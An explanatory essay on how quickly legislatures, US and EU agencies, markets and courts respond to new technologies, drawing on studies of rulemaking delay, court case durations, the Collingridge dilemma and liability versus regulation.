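# How fast governments, markets and courts govern new technologies

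## What does it mean for governance to keep up with a technology?

Governing a technology means shaping how people build and use it, usually to limit the harm it does. Legislatures pass laws, government agencies write binding rules, and judges award damages or order a company to stop a practice. Customers, insurers and professional bodies also set conditions, and a firm that ignores them may lose business. Questions about speed come up most often with frontier technologies, meaning new technologies whose uses and dangers people still understand poorly. Nuclear fission was one in the 1940s, the internet was one in the 1990s, and artificial intelligence (AI) is one now.

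People often complain that governance has failed to keep up with a new technology. The complaint is hard to test because they rarely say who should have acted or by when.

### Four ways to control a business

*The New Comparative Economics* (Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues, 2003) is useful for working out who could act. It sets out four strategies a society can use to control business, ordered by how much power each gives the state. Its example is a company that sells shares to the public, where the aim is honest disclosure.

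A society can rely on market discipline to keep companies honest when they sell shares. A company and its underwriters tell the truth because they will want to raise money again and need investors to believe them. Market discipline is one form of private governance, which is control through reputation, insurance, contracts, industry standards or professional norms rather than state command. It involves no officials who could take bribes or play favourites. But reputation does little to restrain a swindler who plans to sell one fraudulent issue of shares and vanish.

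Cheated investors can also sue under general contract or tort law (tort covers civil wrongs). Court governance is this kind of control through lawsuits, in which judges award damages, order conduct to stop or settle what existing law means. A judge with no stake in the outcome can decide without political favour. Djankov and colleagues are still wary of relying on courts, since a rich defendant can legally hire better lawyers and drag out the case, and some defendants bribe or threaten the judge.

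Regulation gives the state a larger role. An agency tells companies in advance what they must disclose, inspects their books and punishes those who break the rules. State rule-making consists of agency rules and the statutes that legislatures pass. Regulators can specialise and step in before anyone has lost money, but the industry may capture them and turn the rules against new competitors.

The state can instead take over the sale of shares itself. State ownership is the clearest case of central direction, which means control by command from the top of government. Central direction also includes compulsory licensing, orders to firms and state programmes. Djankov and colleagues see a case for state ownership where weaker controls are not enough. They cite prisons, whose inmates have few legal rights and cannot count on markets, courts or even regulators to protect them.

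Real systems mix the four. In one common mix, the state writes the disclosure rule and investors enforce it by suing, because proving that a company left out an item on a statutory list is easier than proving negligence.

Djankov and colleagues place the strategies on a curve called the institutional possibility frontier. The vertical axis measures "disorder", the losses that private parties inflict on one another through theft, fraud, accidents or monopoly pricing. The horizontal axis measures "dictatorship", the losses that the state and its agents inflict through seizure, corrupt rules or favours to well-connected firms. Market discipline lies at the upper left of the curve and state ownership at the lower right. Moving along the curve towards state ownership reduces private harm but raises the risk of abuse by the state.

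If $x$ is the losses from state abuse and $f(x)$ is the disorder that remains when the state has that much power, the best point on the curve is where total loss, $x + f(x)$, is lowest. Because the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens, this is where $f'(x) = -1$, the point at which one more unit of state abuse reduces disorder by exactly one unit. Giving the state more power reduces total loss up to that point and increases it afterwards.

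The curve differs between activities, and technology can move it. Diamond traders deal with each other repeatedly, on roughly equal terms and with little technical change, and they keep order with little help from the state. In the United States after the Civil War, railways and other large firms maimed workers and passengers, then overwhelmed them in court. Djankov and colleagues read the wave of regulation between 1887 and 1917 as an efficient response, because industrial growth had pushed the curve outward and tilted it, so that a small increase in state power now reduced disorder by much more than before.

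On this account, governance keeps up if a society moves to the new best point after a technology has shifted the curve. The diagram has no time axis, so it doesn't show how long the move takes. Djankov and colleagues do discuss speed in the reform of formerly communist economies, but they think earlier writers overrated its importance. They note that Russia made many of its reforms as fast as Central Europe or faster, yet struggled more with corruption and began to grow later.

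### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

Legal scholars have worried more about speed. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than law can adapt to it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which applies the idea to AI policy, credits it to work by Gary Marchant and colleagues in 2011, among others. It treats the slowness as structural, meaning that legal institutions cannot keep up however hard the people in them try. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) says this forces lawmakers either to act without enough facts or to do nothing.

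A faster legislature would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, a related problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in the life of a technology, people can change it easily but do not know what its effects will be. Later they know the effects, but "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote from his book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then firms have invested, users have changed their habits, and both have reasons to resist. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers constantly cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct. He advised, for example, keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure.

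*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that it is real, but much weaker in practice than its starkest form suggests. One reason is that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, emits pollutants that chemists already understand and regulators already know how to limit. Efforts to control car pollution began only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, but they did catch up.

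The harder cases involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm, sometimes in a familiar product. Industry, for example, was already using chlorofluorocarbons on a large scale when Molina and Rowland worked out in the 1970s that these chemicals destroy the ozone layer. The article therefore suggests that an unfamiliar danger predicts delay better than an unfamiliar technology does. It relies on well-known cases rather than a systematic sample, and its author admits to generalizing broadly, so the pattern is only plausible.

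### When does law need to change at all?

Talk of law falling behind suggests that new technology generally calls for new law. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, denies it. Killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device, and the latest model of car is subject to the ordinary rules of the road. In most instances, on her view, there is little catching up to do. Trouble arises only when a technology makes new kinds of conduct possible and existing law handles that conduct badly, which can happen in four ways:

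- The law becomes uncertain. In 1955 a court had to decide when and where an acceptance sent by telex formed a contract. Telex was instant, like the telephone, but written, like a letter, and the law had one rule for telephone calls and another for the post. The court chose the telephone rule, though it could have argued its way to the other.
- The technology removes the reason for a rule. Landowners once owned the air above their land up to the heavens, which troubled nobody until balloonists began to cross other people's fields.
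- A rule covers too much or too little. In 1984 the Australian Parliament added computer programs to the "literary works" that copyright protects.
- No existing rule deals with the new conduct, and there is a reason to discourage or promote it. A government might require clinics to hold a licence for in vitro fertilisation so that patients are safe.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, kept essentially the same four situations and criticized the image of a race between law and technology, which wrongly assumes that each is at some measurable stage of progress. Some new technologies, such as the electric can opener, need no statute. People can sensibly measure how long lawmakers or judges take to clarify or amend the law once one of the four situations has arisen. A legislature's silence may not be a failure, particularly since courts have to decide the disputes that reach them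 anyway.

Dickinson takes the objection much further. He argues that fraud is still fraud whatever tool the fraudster uses, and that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". One of his main examples is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at people who broke into government computers. In 1996 Congress extended it to almost every computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors and employers could then argue that an office worker who broke the company's computer policy had broken federal law, until the Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021. This history is good evidence that a technology-specific statute can work badly as technology changes, but weaker evidence that the older general law would have dealt adequately with hackers in 1986. A patient's right to sue a careless fertility clinic also would not replace a licence,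 which the clinic needs before it treats anyone.

### Four clocks

"Slow" can refer to several different delays. Economics textbooks have long divided the delay in monetary policy into a recognition lag, an implementation lag and an impact lag, as Econlib's *what do you mean by policy lags* recounts. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes a similar division for robots that run on AI models, separating the time it takes to see the effects, to start a response and to get help to the workers affected. For technology in general, it is enough to distinguish four delays.

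Recognition time runs from a technology's first use to the point where a governing body treats it as a problem. For chlorofluorocarbons it lasted decades because nobody knew they caused a problem. Seeing only some deployments can also mislead. Liu points out that officials may respond quickly to those they see while most go unreported.

Decision time runs from recognising the problem to adopting a rule, a ruling or a standard. This is a stricter measure than Liu's, which counts the opening of a formal review as a response. Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations, which seems right.

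Effect time runs from adoption to a change in what people do. Revision time is how long it takes to correct a rule, ruling or standard that proves wrong or out of date. Correcting the widest reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act took 25 years, from the 1996 amendment to the Supreme Court's 2021 decision. Some rules become outdated almost at once. The US Audio Home Recording Act set up royalties on digital audio recorders, but people went on to copy music with personal computers, which made the scheme nearly irrelevant.

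An invented example shows why delays in recognising a problem, adopting a rule and changing conduct should be measured separately. Two governments recognise the same problem on the same day. Regime A adopts a rule after 2 months, but firms take another 36 to change their conduct, perhaps because the rule is vague and there are no inspectors. Regime B debates for 24 months before adopting a rule, but firms have already prepared for it and change their conduct in another 3. A is 22 months ahead by date of adoption, yet B controls the technology after 27 months (24 + 3) and A only after 38 (2 + 36). Cagan and Schwartz made the same point about central banks, where a long lag between a change in the money supply and its effects can cancel the advantage of acting quickly. The date of recognition also matters, because if B had noticed the problem a year later than A, A would have controlled the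 technology a month before B.

The example assumes that control arrives on a single day. Suppose instead that compliance rises steadily from the day a rule is adopted, and that the technology injures 100 people a month when nobody complies. Regime A then has 2,000 injuries, 200 before its rule and 1,800 while compliance rises. Regime B has 2,550, of which 2,400 come before its rule. A now has fewer injuries, although B still reaches full control first. The comparison therefore depends on how much partial compliance helps. It helps with car exhaust, because each cleaner car reduces pollution, but it helps much less with a danger that one careless laboratory could release.

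### How fast is fast enough?

Whether governance keeps up with a technology depends on when the harm begins. In the simple version of the example, control comes all at once. If serious harm would begin in month 40, both regimes are in time and B's 11-month lead makes no difference. If it would begin in month 30, only B is in time. If it would begin in month 12, both are late, and what matters then is whether anyone can undo the damage.

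*Social Control of Technological Risks* judges pollution control favourably only if the harm that builds up before controls catch up causes no sudden collapse or irreversible loss. Late control may be good enough when people can repair the harm, and waiting has some merit because acting too early has its own drawbacks. If the harm can't be repaired, deciding quickly is little use when the problem is recognised only after the damage is done.

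Some harms happen too fast for any legislature, court or regulator to respond before they are over. Chesterman, in *Move Fast and Break Things*, distinguishes the speed at which a technology operates from the speed at which inventors improve it. He gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when a trillion dollars vanished from the New York Stock Exchange and most of it then came back. Exchanges have since looked for ways to slow automated trading, and circuit breakers can slow or stop it. Chesterman doubts that such devices will deal with every problem that fast AI systems raise. But they cut the decision time in the next crash to almost nothing, because the exchange has already decided what to do.

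## How long do legislatures and agencies take to make a rule?

Most measured durations for government rule-making come from American agencies, which publish dated notices as they work on a rule. Agency officials also wrote more than 90% of modern American laws, according to an estimate cited in Yackee and Yackee's *Testing the Ossification Thesis*. The durations cover decision time, or often only the last part of it, and range from a few months to about 19 years.

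### How an American agency makes a rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency making a binding rule usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its purpose. Presidents have also required the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) to review larger rules, both before the agency proposes them and before it makes them final. People harmed by a rule can then ask a court to strike it down.

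Much of the time it takes to make a rule passes before the agency proposes it. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) finished between 1981 and 2010. On average, OSHA took about 54 months to get from the first public sign of work to a proposal, and another 39 to reach the final standard. OSHA has to show, for each industry, that meeting a standard is technically possible and that employers can afford it. Its staff generally learn this by visiting workplaces, which requires the employer's consent. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year, and consulting a panel of small businesses takes several more months.

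White House review, done by OIRA, takes up a fairly small part of the total. Public Citizen's *‘Midnight Rules’ Take Years to Cross the Finish Line* (2016) covers "economically significant" rules, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. Between 1999 and 2015, such rules took an average of 2.8 years outside presidential transitions, including 115 days (about 11%) at OIRA. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* looked at a handful of years and found shares between 3% and 9%. OIRA often misses its 120-day limit, according to The Hill's *Obama administration blamed for massive regulatory delays*. These percentages also exclude the months that agencies may spend preparing a draft OIRA will accept.

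Losing in court can delay a rule far longer. After two defeats over its first benzene standards, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent one. Agencies have good reason to expect a lawsuit over a large rule. Johnson, in *Ossification's demise*, found that 75% of the economically significant rules the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) finished between 2001 and 2005 were challenged in court. In most of the studies Johnson reviews, judges struck down 30% to 40% of the rules that came before them.

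In what lawyers call hard look review, judges expect a detailed account of the agency's evidence and reasoning. The statute asks only for a "concise general statement", but these statements have grown much longer as agencies try to protect themselves from critical courts (Phillips and Moffa, 2026, *Regulatory History and Judicial Review*). Judges also reject a final rule if the proposal did not adequately foreshadow it, which pushes agencies to do most of the work before they propose anything (Pierce, 2012, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*).

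### Has rule-making ossified?

Ossification is the claim that added procedures have made agency rule-making slow and rigid. The classic statement of it is McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). Agencies had adopted notice-and-comment rule-making as a better way to make policy than deciding case by case, but McGarity argued that extra procedures, analysis and outside review had removed much of that advantage. He wrote that OSHA and the Federal Trade Commission had once issued rules in six months to two years and now needed more than five years. He was perhaps more worried that agencies would turn to methods of making policy that gave the public less say.

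If McGarity is right, agencies would propose fewer rules, abandon more of them and take longer over the rest. Yackee and Yackee tested this on the Department of the Interior, which manages public land and wildlife. They collected its 2,718 final notice-and-comment rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared those proposed up to 1975 with those proposed later. The department issued over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it finished 88% of its proposals, nearly the same as the earlier 89%.

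The agency's rulemaking slowed down. Before 1976, the agency finished about 80% of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, but afterwards it finished only about 40% in that time. The share finished within a year fell from about 90% to 65%, and it took about two years to finish 90% of the later rules.

Yackee and Yackee still consider the evidence of a serious problem fairly weak, because only 17 rules took five years or more. They also suspect that the department used to move too fast. In 1959 the National Park Service answered any comments on one rule only by saying that it had considered "all relevant matters presented". In 1986, when it restricted signs and structures in Lafayette Park in Washington, it used nearly 6,000 words to summarise and answer comments. This is a reasonable defence of slower rule-making, but in making it they concede McGarity's point that the process became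 slower.

*In Search of Slowness*, an essay by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese in The Regulatory Review, describes an earlier study in which the Yackees tested whether procedural burdens slow rulemaking. They analyzed 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Agencies finished most of them well within two years of the proposal. Rules that had to go through White House review moved faster than other rules, even after the Yackees allowed for budgets, deadlines and similar factors. So did rules subject to each of the three other procedural burdens they tested. White House review was associated with extra delay only among the few rules that had already been delayed for other reasons.

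The Yackees guess that agencies pay more attention to rules that OIRA will read. If so, the extra attention speeds up the rule, though the review itself may still slow it down. Comparing reviewed rules with unreviewed ones can't show how fast the same rule would have moved without the review, but it does count against the idea that each new procedure adds a visible delay. In *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) looked at all federal agencies since 1983 and again found no sign that procedures systematically hamper them. Johnson's results for the EPA are similar. The agency took 1.5 to 2 years on average to finish a rule after proposing it, and it finished economically significant rules sooner than the others.

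Pierce, who says he accepted the ossification claim long ago, objects that such studies mix trivial rules with major ones. He agrees that most of the thousands of rules agencies issue each year go through quickly, but his claim is about the hundred or so economically significant rules, where the stakes are high and opponents fight. He also objects to measuring time from the proposal, citing a study by Wagner and colleagues of 90 EPA rule-makings in which the agency worked for an average of 4 years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it.

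Both objections are sound, but Pierce then overreaches by applying the EPA ratio to the Interior Department and concluding that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That calculation assumes the rules took two years after the proposal, but most took less than one. For a rule that took one year after the proposal, the same ratio gives a total of under four years. The ratio also comes from EPA standards on toxic air pollution, which makes it an odd choice for a set of rules that he faults for including so many minor ones.

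Pierce and McGarity disagree about when ossification began. McGarity dated it to the second half of the 1970s, and the Yackees chose their dividing line to match. Pierce thinks courts had already burdened agencies before then, and that the Supreme Court lifted part of the burden in 1973 and 1978. He prefers to compare the present with the period before 1906, when judges rarely reviewed agencies. A federal board needed five years to reduce steamboat explosions in the 1850s, whereas the modern car safety agency spent twenty years on a rule about one well-known hazard. Two hand-picked cases are weak evidence, and Coglianese makes the same criticism of much of the older evidence for ossification.

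### Why do the figures differ so much?

The US government finished an efficiency rule for washing machines in 2001. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, says the rule took 97 days from proposal to final version, while Public Citizen, an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, says it took more than six years to develop. Both can be right because they start counting from different dates.

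Two studies of large rules start counting before the proposal, on the day a rule first appears in the Unified Agenda, the government's twice-yearly list of rules in preparation. One is from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that believes agencies face too few obstacles. The other is *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), from Public Citizen, which holds the opposite view.

| Study | Rules counted | Count starts at | Time to final rule |
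|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | Proposal | 65% within a year, 90% in about two |
| Johnson | EPA, finished 2001–2005 | Proposal | 1.5 to 2 years on average |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Agenda | Median of 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, over 20 years of data | First listing in the Agenda | Average of 2.4 years |
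| GAO | 58 OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | First public sign of work | Average of 7 years 9 months |

Cato and Public Citizen measure the same kind of rule from the same starting point, but Cato gets 13 months and Public Citizen gets about 29. Part of the gap arises because Cato reports the median, the time by which agencies had finished half the rules, while Public Citizen reports the mean, which a few very slow rules can raise a lot. If five rules took 6, 10, 13, 24 and 120 months, the median would be 13 months and the mean nearly 35. Of the 361 rules in Cato's data, 40 took more than five years. Cato also counted 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal, and leaving those out raises its median to 440 days, or about 14 months.

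The median is the better estimate of how long an ordinary large rule takes. A contested rule could take much longer than the median, and rules on a frontier technology may well be contested.

Agencies also differ widely in speed. In Cato's data, the agency that runs Medicare typically needed just over a year to make a rule, while the EPA's air office needed two and a half. OSHA finished only four major rules in the decade, and they took ten years on average. Because OSHA is unusually slow, GAO's figure for it doesn't represent the whole government. OSHA's standards took 70 months on average in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, which does not fit well with the simple explanation that rulemaking slowed as procedures accumulated.

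Public Citizen reports that the time taken to make large rules rose to 3.4 years for those finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first part of 2016. Some of this rise may come from an outgoing administration finishing its hardest rules. Rules finished during the presidential transitions of 2000 and 2008 also took longer than usual, at 3.6 years.

All these studies leave out unfinished rules. OSHA began work on a silica dust standard in 1997 and had not finished it when GAO calculated its average in 2012, so the average excludes it. The standard took more than 19 years. The studies also leave out rules that an agency wanted but never proposed because it expected to lose in court. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this, and the omission may be the most serious gap in the case against ossification.

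### How long do laws take?

An agency can make rules only under a law, so if no suitable law exists, the legislature must pass one first. A disaster can make it act faster. An explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 coal miners in 1968, and Congress passed a mine safety act the next year. The Bureau of Mines, which had typically proposed three or four rules a year, proposed 44 in the following three years.

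The European Union has better statistics on ordinary legislation. The European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, must agree on the same text. They have up to three rounds, called readings, to do so. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the text in closed meetings called trilogues, and they held 973 of these during the 2019–2024 term. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86% of proposals passed at first reading.

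Those laws took an average of 17 months from the Commission's proposal, and laws that went to a second reading took 39, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024). Nearly all the second-reading laws set up spending programmes that the Commission had proposed in 2018, and an election and then the pandemic delayed their passage. The average for all 415 laws was 20 months, or 24 without urgent procedures, which averaged 1.7 months. The AI Act took about three years, well over the average.

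The EU treaty sets no deadline for a first reading, so a proposal can stall for years if governments disagree. The Council held up a directive about women on company boards for ten years. Negotiators reached deals in 2019 and 2021 on a 2016 proposal to coordinate social security, but member governments rejected both. That proposal was still unfinished in 2024, and the average leaves it out, along with 43 proposals that the Commission withdrew during the term.

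In the EU, the type of law affects adoption time more than the number of member states does. Ovadek's *Legislative Output of the European Union* compared 16,289 EU acts and found that directives took about 19 months longer to adopt than regulations. Each additional member state added only a few days, so growth from 15 members to 27 would account for less than two months. Directives also need more time after adoption, because each country must write them into its own law.

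The EU's 24 months and Public Citizen's 2.4 years cover different stages of making a rule, so they don't show that the two systems are about equally fast. The European figure leaves out everything the Commission did before its proposal, and the American one leaves out the time Congress took to pass the underlying law.

### Faster routes and what they cost

An agency in a hurry can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. In July 2010 the Obama administration used one to make health plans cover preventive care, before the rule had appeared in the Unified Agenda. The people affected can't point out mistakes until the rule already binds them. Raso (2015), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, notes that many scholars value the comment process as a check on arbitrary decisions and a source of information. Losing that information could be harmful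 with a frontier technology, since the firms building it often know things that the agency does not.

OSHA can also issue an emergency temporary standard without the usual comments and hearings if it can show that workers face a grave danger. It is then supposed to issue a permanent standard within six months, but its standards take over seven years on average. GAO found that OSHA did not use this power between 1983 and 2012, because it struggled to gather the evidence the law requires. That requirement makes the emergency route of little use against dangers that are still poorly understood.

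Deadlines can speed up rulemaking, but not reliably. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA standards, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. But Congress had also excused OSHA from some of the procedures for at least three of the nine, so the deadlines can't account for the whole difference. Pierce says that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets.

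Backing from the White House may matter more. Congress passed major laws on health insurance and banking in 2010, and by the end of 2012 agencies had finished 61 major rules under them. Other work can suffer when one rule gets priority. Officials and experts told GAO that a shift towards one OSHA standard took attention away from several others.

Some agencies write rules faster because they are better organised. Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, studied large rules that agencies proposed between 2007 and 2010. Some agencies had economists, lawyers and technical experts work together from the start, while others had one office write the rule and pass it round for approval. Each additional type of staff closely involved was associated with a drop of more than 30% in the time to finish a rule, but courts also overturned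 faster rules more often.

An agency can publish guidance instead of making a rule. Guidance is a form of soft law, which consists of guidelines, codes and standards that set expectations without direct legal force. It can be quick because the agency doesn't have to issue a proposal or hold a comment period. But Johnson notes that businesses then have more trouble finding out what the law requires, and the public has less opportunity to shape or challenge the policy.

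An agency can also save time at the start by adopting a standard that industry has already written. The law that created OSHA required it to adopt existing consensus standards within two years and let it skip public comment. OSHA adopted about 200 this way. Most have not changed since, despite decades of new machinery, because updating them requires the full rulemaking procedure.

Sometimes an agency does not need a new rule. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA used that duty to cite a large retailer without first writing a standard on crowd control, though only after holiday crowds had crushed a worker to death.

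## How quickly do courts respond to a new technology?

A court can apply existing law to a new technology as soon as somebody brings a case, without waiting for a new statute or agency rule. A judge can issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, within days or months. But a final judgment after a trial usually takes years, and courts across a country may need decades to agree on what the law means. The threat of a lawsuit can change what firms do before anyone files one.

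### How long does a lawsuit take?

Injunctions are fast because a judge can grant one before the trial, to prevent harm while the case continues. In an emergency, a US federal judge can order a defendant to stop before hearing the defendant's side, although the order normally lasts no more than 14 days. A preliminary injunction lasts longer but can take months to get. Record companies won one against the music-sharing service Napster in 2000, less than eight months after they sued. But the judge has to decide who will probably win before seeing all the evidence, and may have to withdraw the order later.

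Final decisions take longer. According to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5. U.S. District Courts* (2025), half of the federal civil cases that ended in the year to September 2025 had taken less than 15.6 months. The time varied a great deal with how the case ended:

| When the case ended | Cases | Median months from filing |
|---|---|---|
| Without any court action | 52,285 | 5.1 |
| After court action, before the pretrial stage | 276,057 | 18.8 |
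| During or after the pretrial stage | 25,439 | 15.9 |
| During trial | 1,462 | 30.7 |
| All cases | 355,243 | 15.6 |

About 0.4% of cases ended during a trial. The median time for these cases ranged from 17.8 months in eastern Pennsylvania to 42.3 months in Delaware, although each district had fewer than 50 of them.

The overall median time to close a case is a poor guide to how fast courts work. It rose from 8.1 months in the year to June 2024 to 22.5 the next year, then fell to 6.9 (U.S. Courts, 2026). The rise probably came from judges clearing a backlog. The median counts a case only when it closes, so closing many old cases at once makes the courts look slow. That year, the number of civil cases more than three years old fell from 261,163 to 124,112. Many of those old cases were probably claims about faulty earplugs, which had dominated federal civil filings since 2020, according to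 CPR's *MDL Cases Soar*.

The time from filing to trial is steadier: it stayed between 28 and 36 months over the same six years and was 33.7 months in the latest one. A lawsuit that reaches trial takes about as long as a large federal rule, which takes 2.4 years by Public Citizen's count. Neither figure includes the time before the case was filed or the rule first appeared on a public list. A judgment also binds only the parties, not a whole industry as a rule does, and the loser can appeal. Bennett Moses calls both lawsuits and legislation slow, and she doesn't think legislatures necessarily act first.

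Court procedure accounts for some of the differences in speed between countries. For *Courts* (2002), Djankov, La Porta and colleagues worked with law firms in 109 countries to find out how a landlord evicts a tenant who has stopped paying rent, and how someone collects on a bounced cheque. The lawyers described each step and estimated how many days it would take. Cases took longer in countries with more formal procedures, such as those that required more written documents or made people hire a lawyer. The courts in these countries were no fairer or more consistent.

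The disputes were deliberately simple, so the study can't show how long a case about a frontier technology would take. It also doesn't prove that formality makes courts worse. Djankov and colleagues note elsewhere that countries adopt formal procedures to protect judges from bribes and threats, so bad courts may be partly the cause of formality. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that courts are slow because they are careful.

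### From one judgment to settled law

A judgment settles one dispute. Later judges may follow it, but they can decline to if the facts differ in an important way, and the first case about a new technology always differs somehow from older ones. Establishing a rule that everyone can rely on may take several cases and an appeal to a high court.

English courts were particularly slow to settle whether flying over someone's land is trespass. In 1815, a court dealing with a board that stuck out over a garden observed that a strict view of landowners' rights would make a balloonist liable to the occupier of every field he crossed. Another English court was still considering the question in a case reported in 1978. The delay may have done little harm, because lawyers could guess the answer from the remark about balloons. People can often live with an unsettled rule, and businesses can deal with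 some of the uncertainty in their contracts.

Sometimes a legislature acts before the courts have ruled. Australia's Parliament extended copyright to computer programs in 1984, two years before the High Court decided, in a dispute between Apple and Computer Edge, whether the earlier law had already covered them.

When a judge changes the law, the new rule applies to the people in the case, who acted before they could know it. Legislatures usually avoid this by making new laws apply only to future conduct.

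### Why might courts adapt better?

Bennett Moses thinks legislatures should often wait to see what the courts do, then step in if the results are bad. One reason is that courts have to answer the questions raised in the disputes before them. Another is that judges can adjust judge-made rules more easily than statutes.

She imagines a rule that makes anyone driving a horse-drawn carriage pay for injuries to pedestrians. A judge could hardly apply the rule to cars if it were in a statute, because a car is not a horse-drawn carriage. But if the rule came from earlier cases, a judge could extend it to cars because they endanger pedestrians in the same way. Real statutes have this problem too. A 1995 law in the Australian state of Victoria regulated the transfer of an embryo to "the body of a woman", so it would not cover an artificial womb.

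A lawsuit can also give people harmed by a technology a fairer hearing. Internet companies have good reason to lobby early, but few people lobby about online libel before someone has libelled them. Once that happens, both sides have a reason to hire a lawyer.

Legislatures can get some of the same flexibility by writing broad laws. Lawyers call a precise legal test a rule and a general one a standard. A numerical speed limit is a rule, while the ban on driving at an unreasonable speed that Montana tried from 1995 to 1998 is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, whom Dickinson quotes, pointed out that rules take more work to write, because lawmakers work out the details in advance. Standards are harder to predict and apply, because judges work out the details afterwards.

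If a rule costs $R$ more to write than a standard but saves $s$ in each dispute, it pays for itself after $R/s$ disputes. If $R$ is $1 million and $s$ is $5,000, for example, the rule needs to last for 200 disputes. If the technology changes so fast that the rule is useless after 50, a standard would have been cheaper. But if the technology spreads so fast that it causes 1,000 disputes in its first year, the rule is worth writing even if it lasts only that year. Frontier technologies often change fast, which favours standards, and also spread fast, which favours rules.

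Dickinson concludes that when facts change faster than Congress or agencies can react, courts applying broad laws will typically respond better. A broad law lets lawmakers decide sooner because they can leave out the details, but the people who have to obey it may then wait years to learn what it requires.

### A 35-year wait

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, Dickinson's example of a bad technology statute, is also a test of his view of courts. The Act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to certain computers. Federal appeals courts disagreed for decades about whether this covered people who had permission to use a system but used it for a forbidden purpose, so whether they had committed a crime could depend on where they lived.

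The Supreme Court first considered the Act in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police officer had looked up a number plate for personal reasons in a database he was supposed to use only for work. The court ruled six to three that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to obtain the information. The majority warned that the government's reading could make it a crime even to embellish an online dating profile.

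Dickinson blames Congress for the trouble, but the phrase "exceed authorized access" is fairly broad. It is much closer to a standard than to a precise rule such as a speed limit, and it left judges to decide what counted as permission. They took decades to agree, which is some evidence against the claim that courts adapt broad laws quickly.

In his *Van Buren* dissent, Justice Thomas compared the Act with property law, which has long protected owners against people who go beyond what the owner agreed to. Judges applying that older, general law could have reached the broad reading that Dickinson dislikes, though the penalty might have been damages rather than prison.

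The Supreme Court can move much faster than the disagreement over computer access suggests. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down parts of an internet law less than 17 months after the law passed. The computer access disagreement shows how long a question can stay open when no case requires the Court to answer it, but one statute isn't enough to show how long courts normally take.

### Can the threat of a lawsuit work sooner?

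The law of negligence covers a new technology from its first day. Roughly, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution whose cost, $B$, is less than the expected harm it would prevent, $pL$, where $p$ is the probability of harm that the precaution removes and $L$ is the size of that harm. A firm that expects to pay for the harm has a reason to do this calculation before it sells anything, so the law can affect its conduct years before a judge hears a case.

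Suppose a $4,000 precaution removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million accident. The expected harm is $10,000, so the precaution is worth taking. But if only a quarter of such accidents would lead to a successful claim, the firm expects to pay only $2,500 and may skip the precaution. It may also skip it if every victim would win but the firm has only $3 million, because it then expects to pay only $3,000.

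These are two of the four factors that the economist Steven Shavell used in 1984 to compare legal liability with safety regulation:

- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm, which is sensible if it understands the danger best. An agency may know more when finding the danger takes research that no single firm would pay for.
- **Ability to pay.** A firm has too little reason to prevent harm that would cost more than everything it owns.
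- **Likelihood of a suit.** Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or has an uncertain cause.
- **Administrative cost.** Courts spend time only on the disputes that reach them, while an agency has to inspect firms that may never hurt anyone. Each lawsuit can be expensive, however.

With a frontier technology, the first factor often favours lawsuits, since the builders tend to know the most about it. The next two can strongly favour regulation, because a small company could cause a disaster it could never pay for, or a harm that nobody can trace back to it.

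The threat of a lawsuit can also make firms too cautious. Dickinson cites research by Hassan, Houston and Karim, who found that litigation risk discourages companies from investing in risky but innovative projects. This is not always a loss, since firms should drop some risky projects.

Courts can be slow to respond when a harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos. Clarence Borel started work as an insulator in 1936, and he sued asbestos manufacturers in 1969 after learning that he had asbestosis. He died before the trial. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* in 1973, a federal appeals court upheld the verdict in his favour, and many thousands of other workers later sued. Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims against it.

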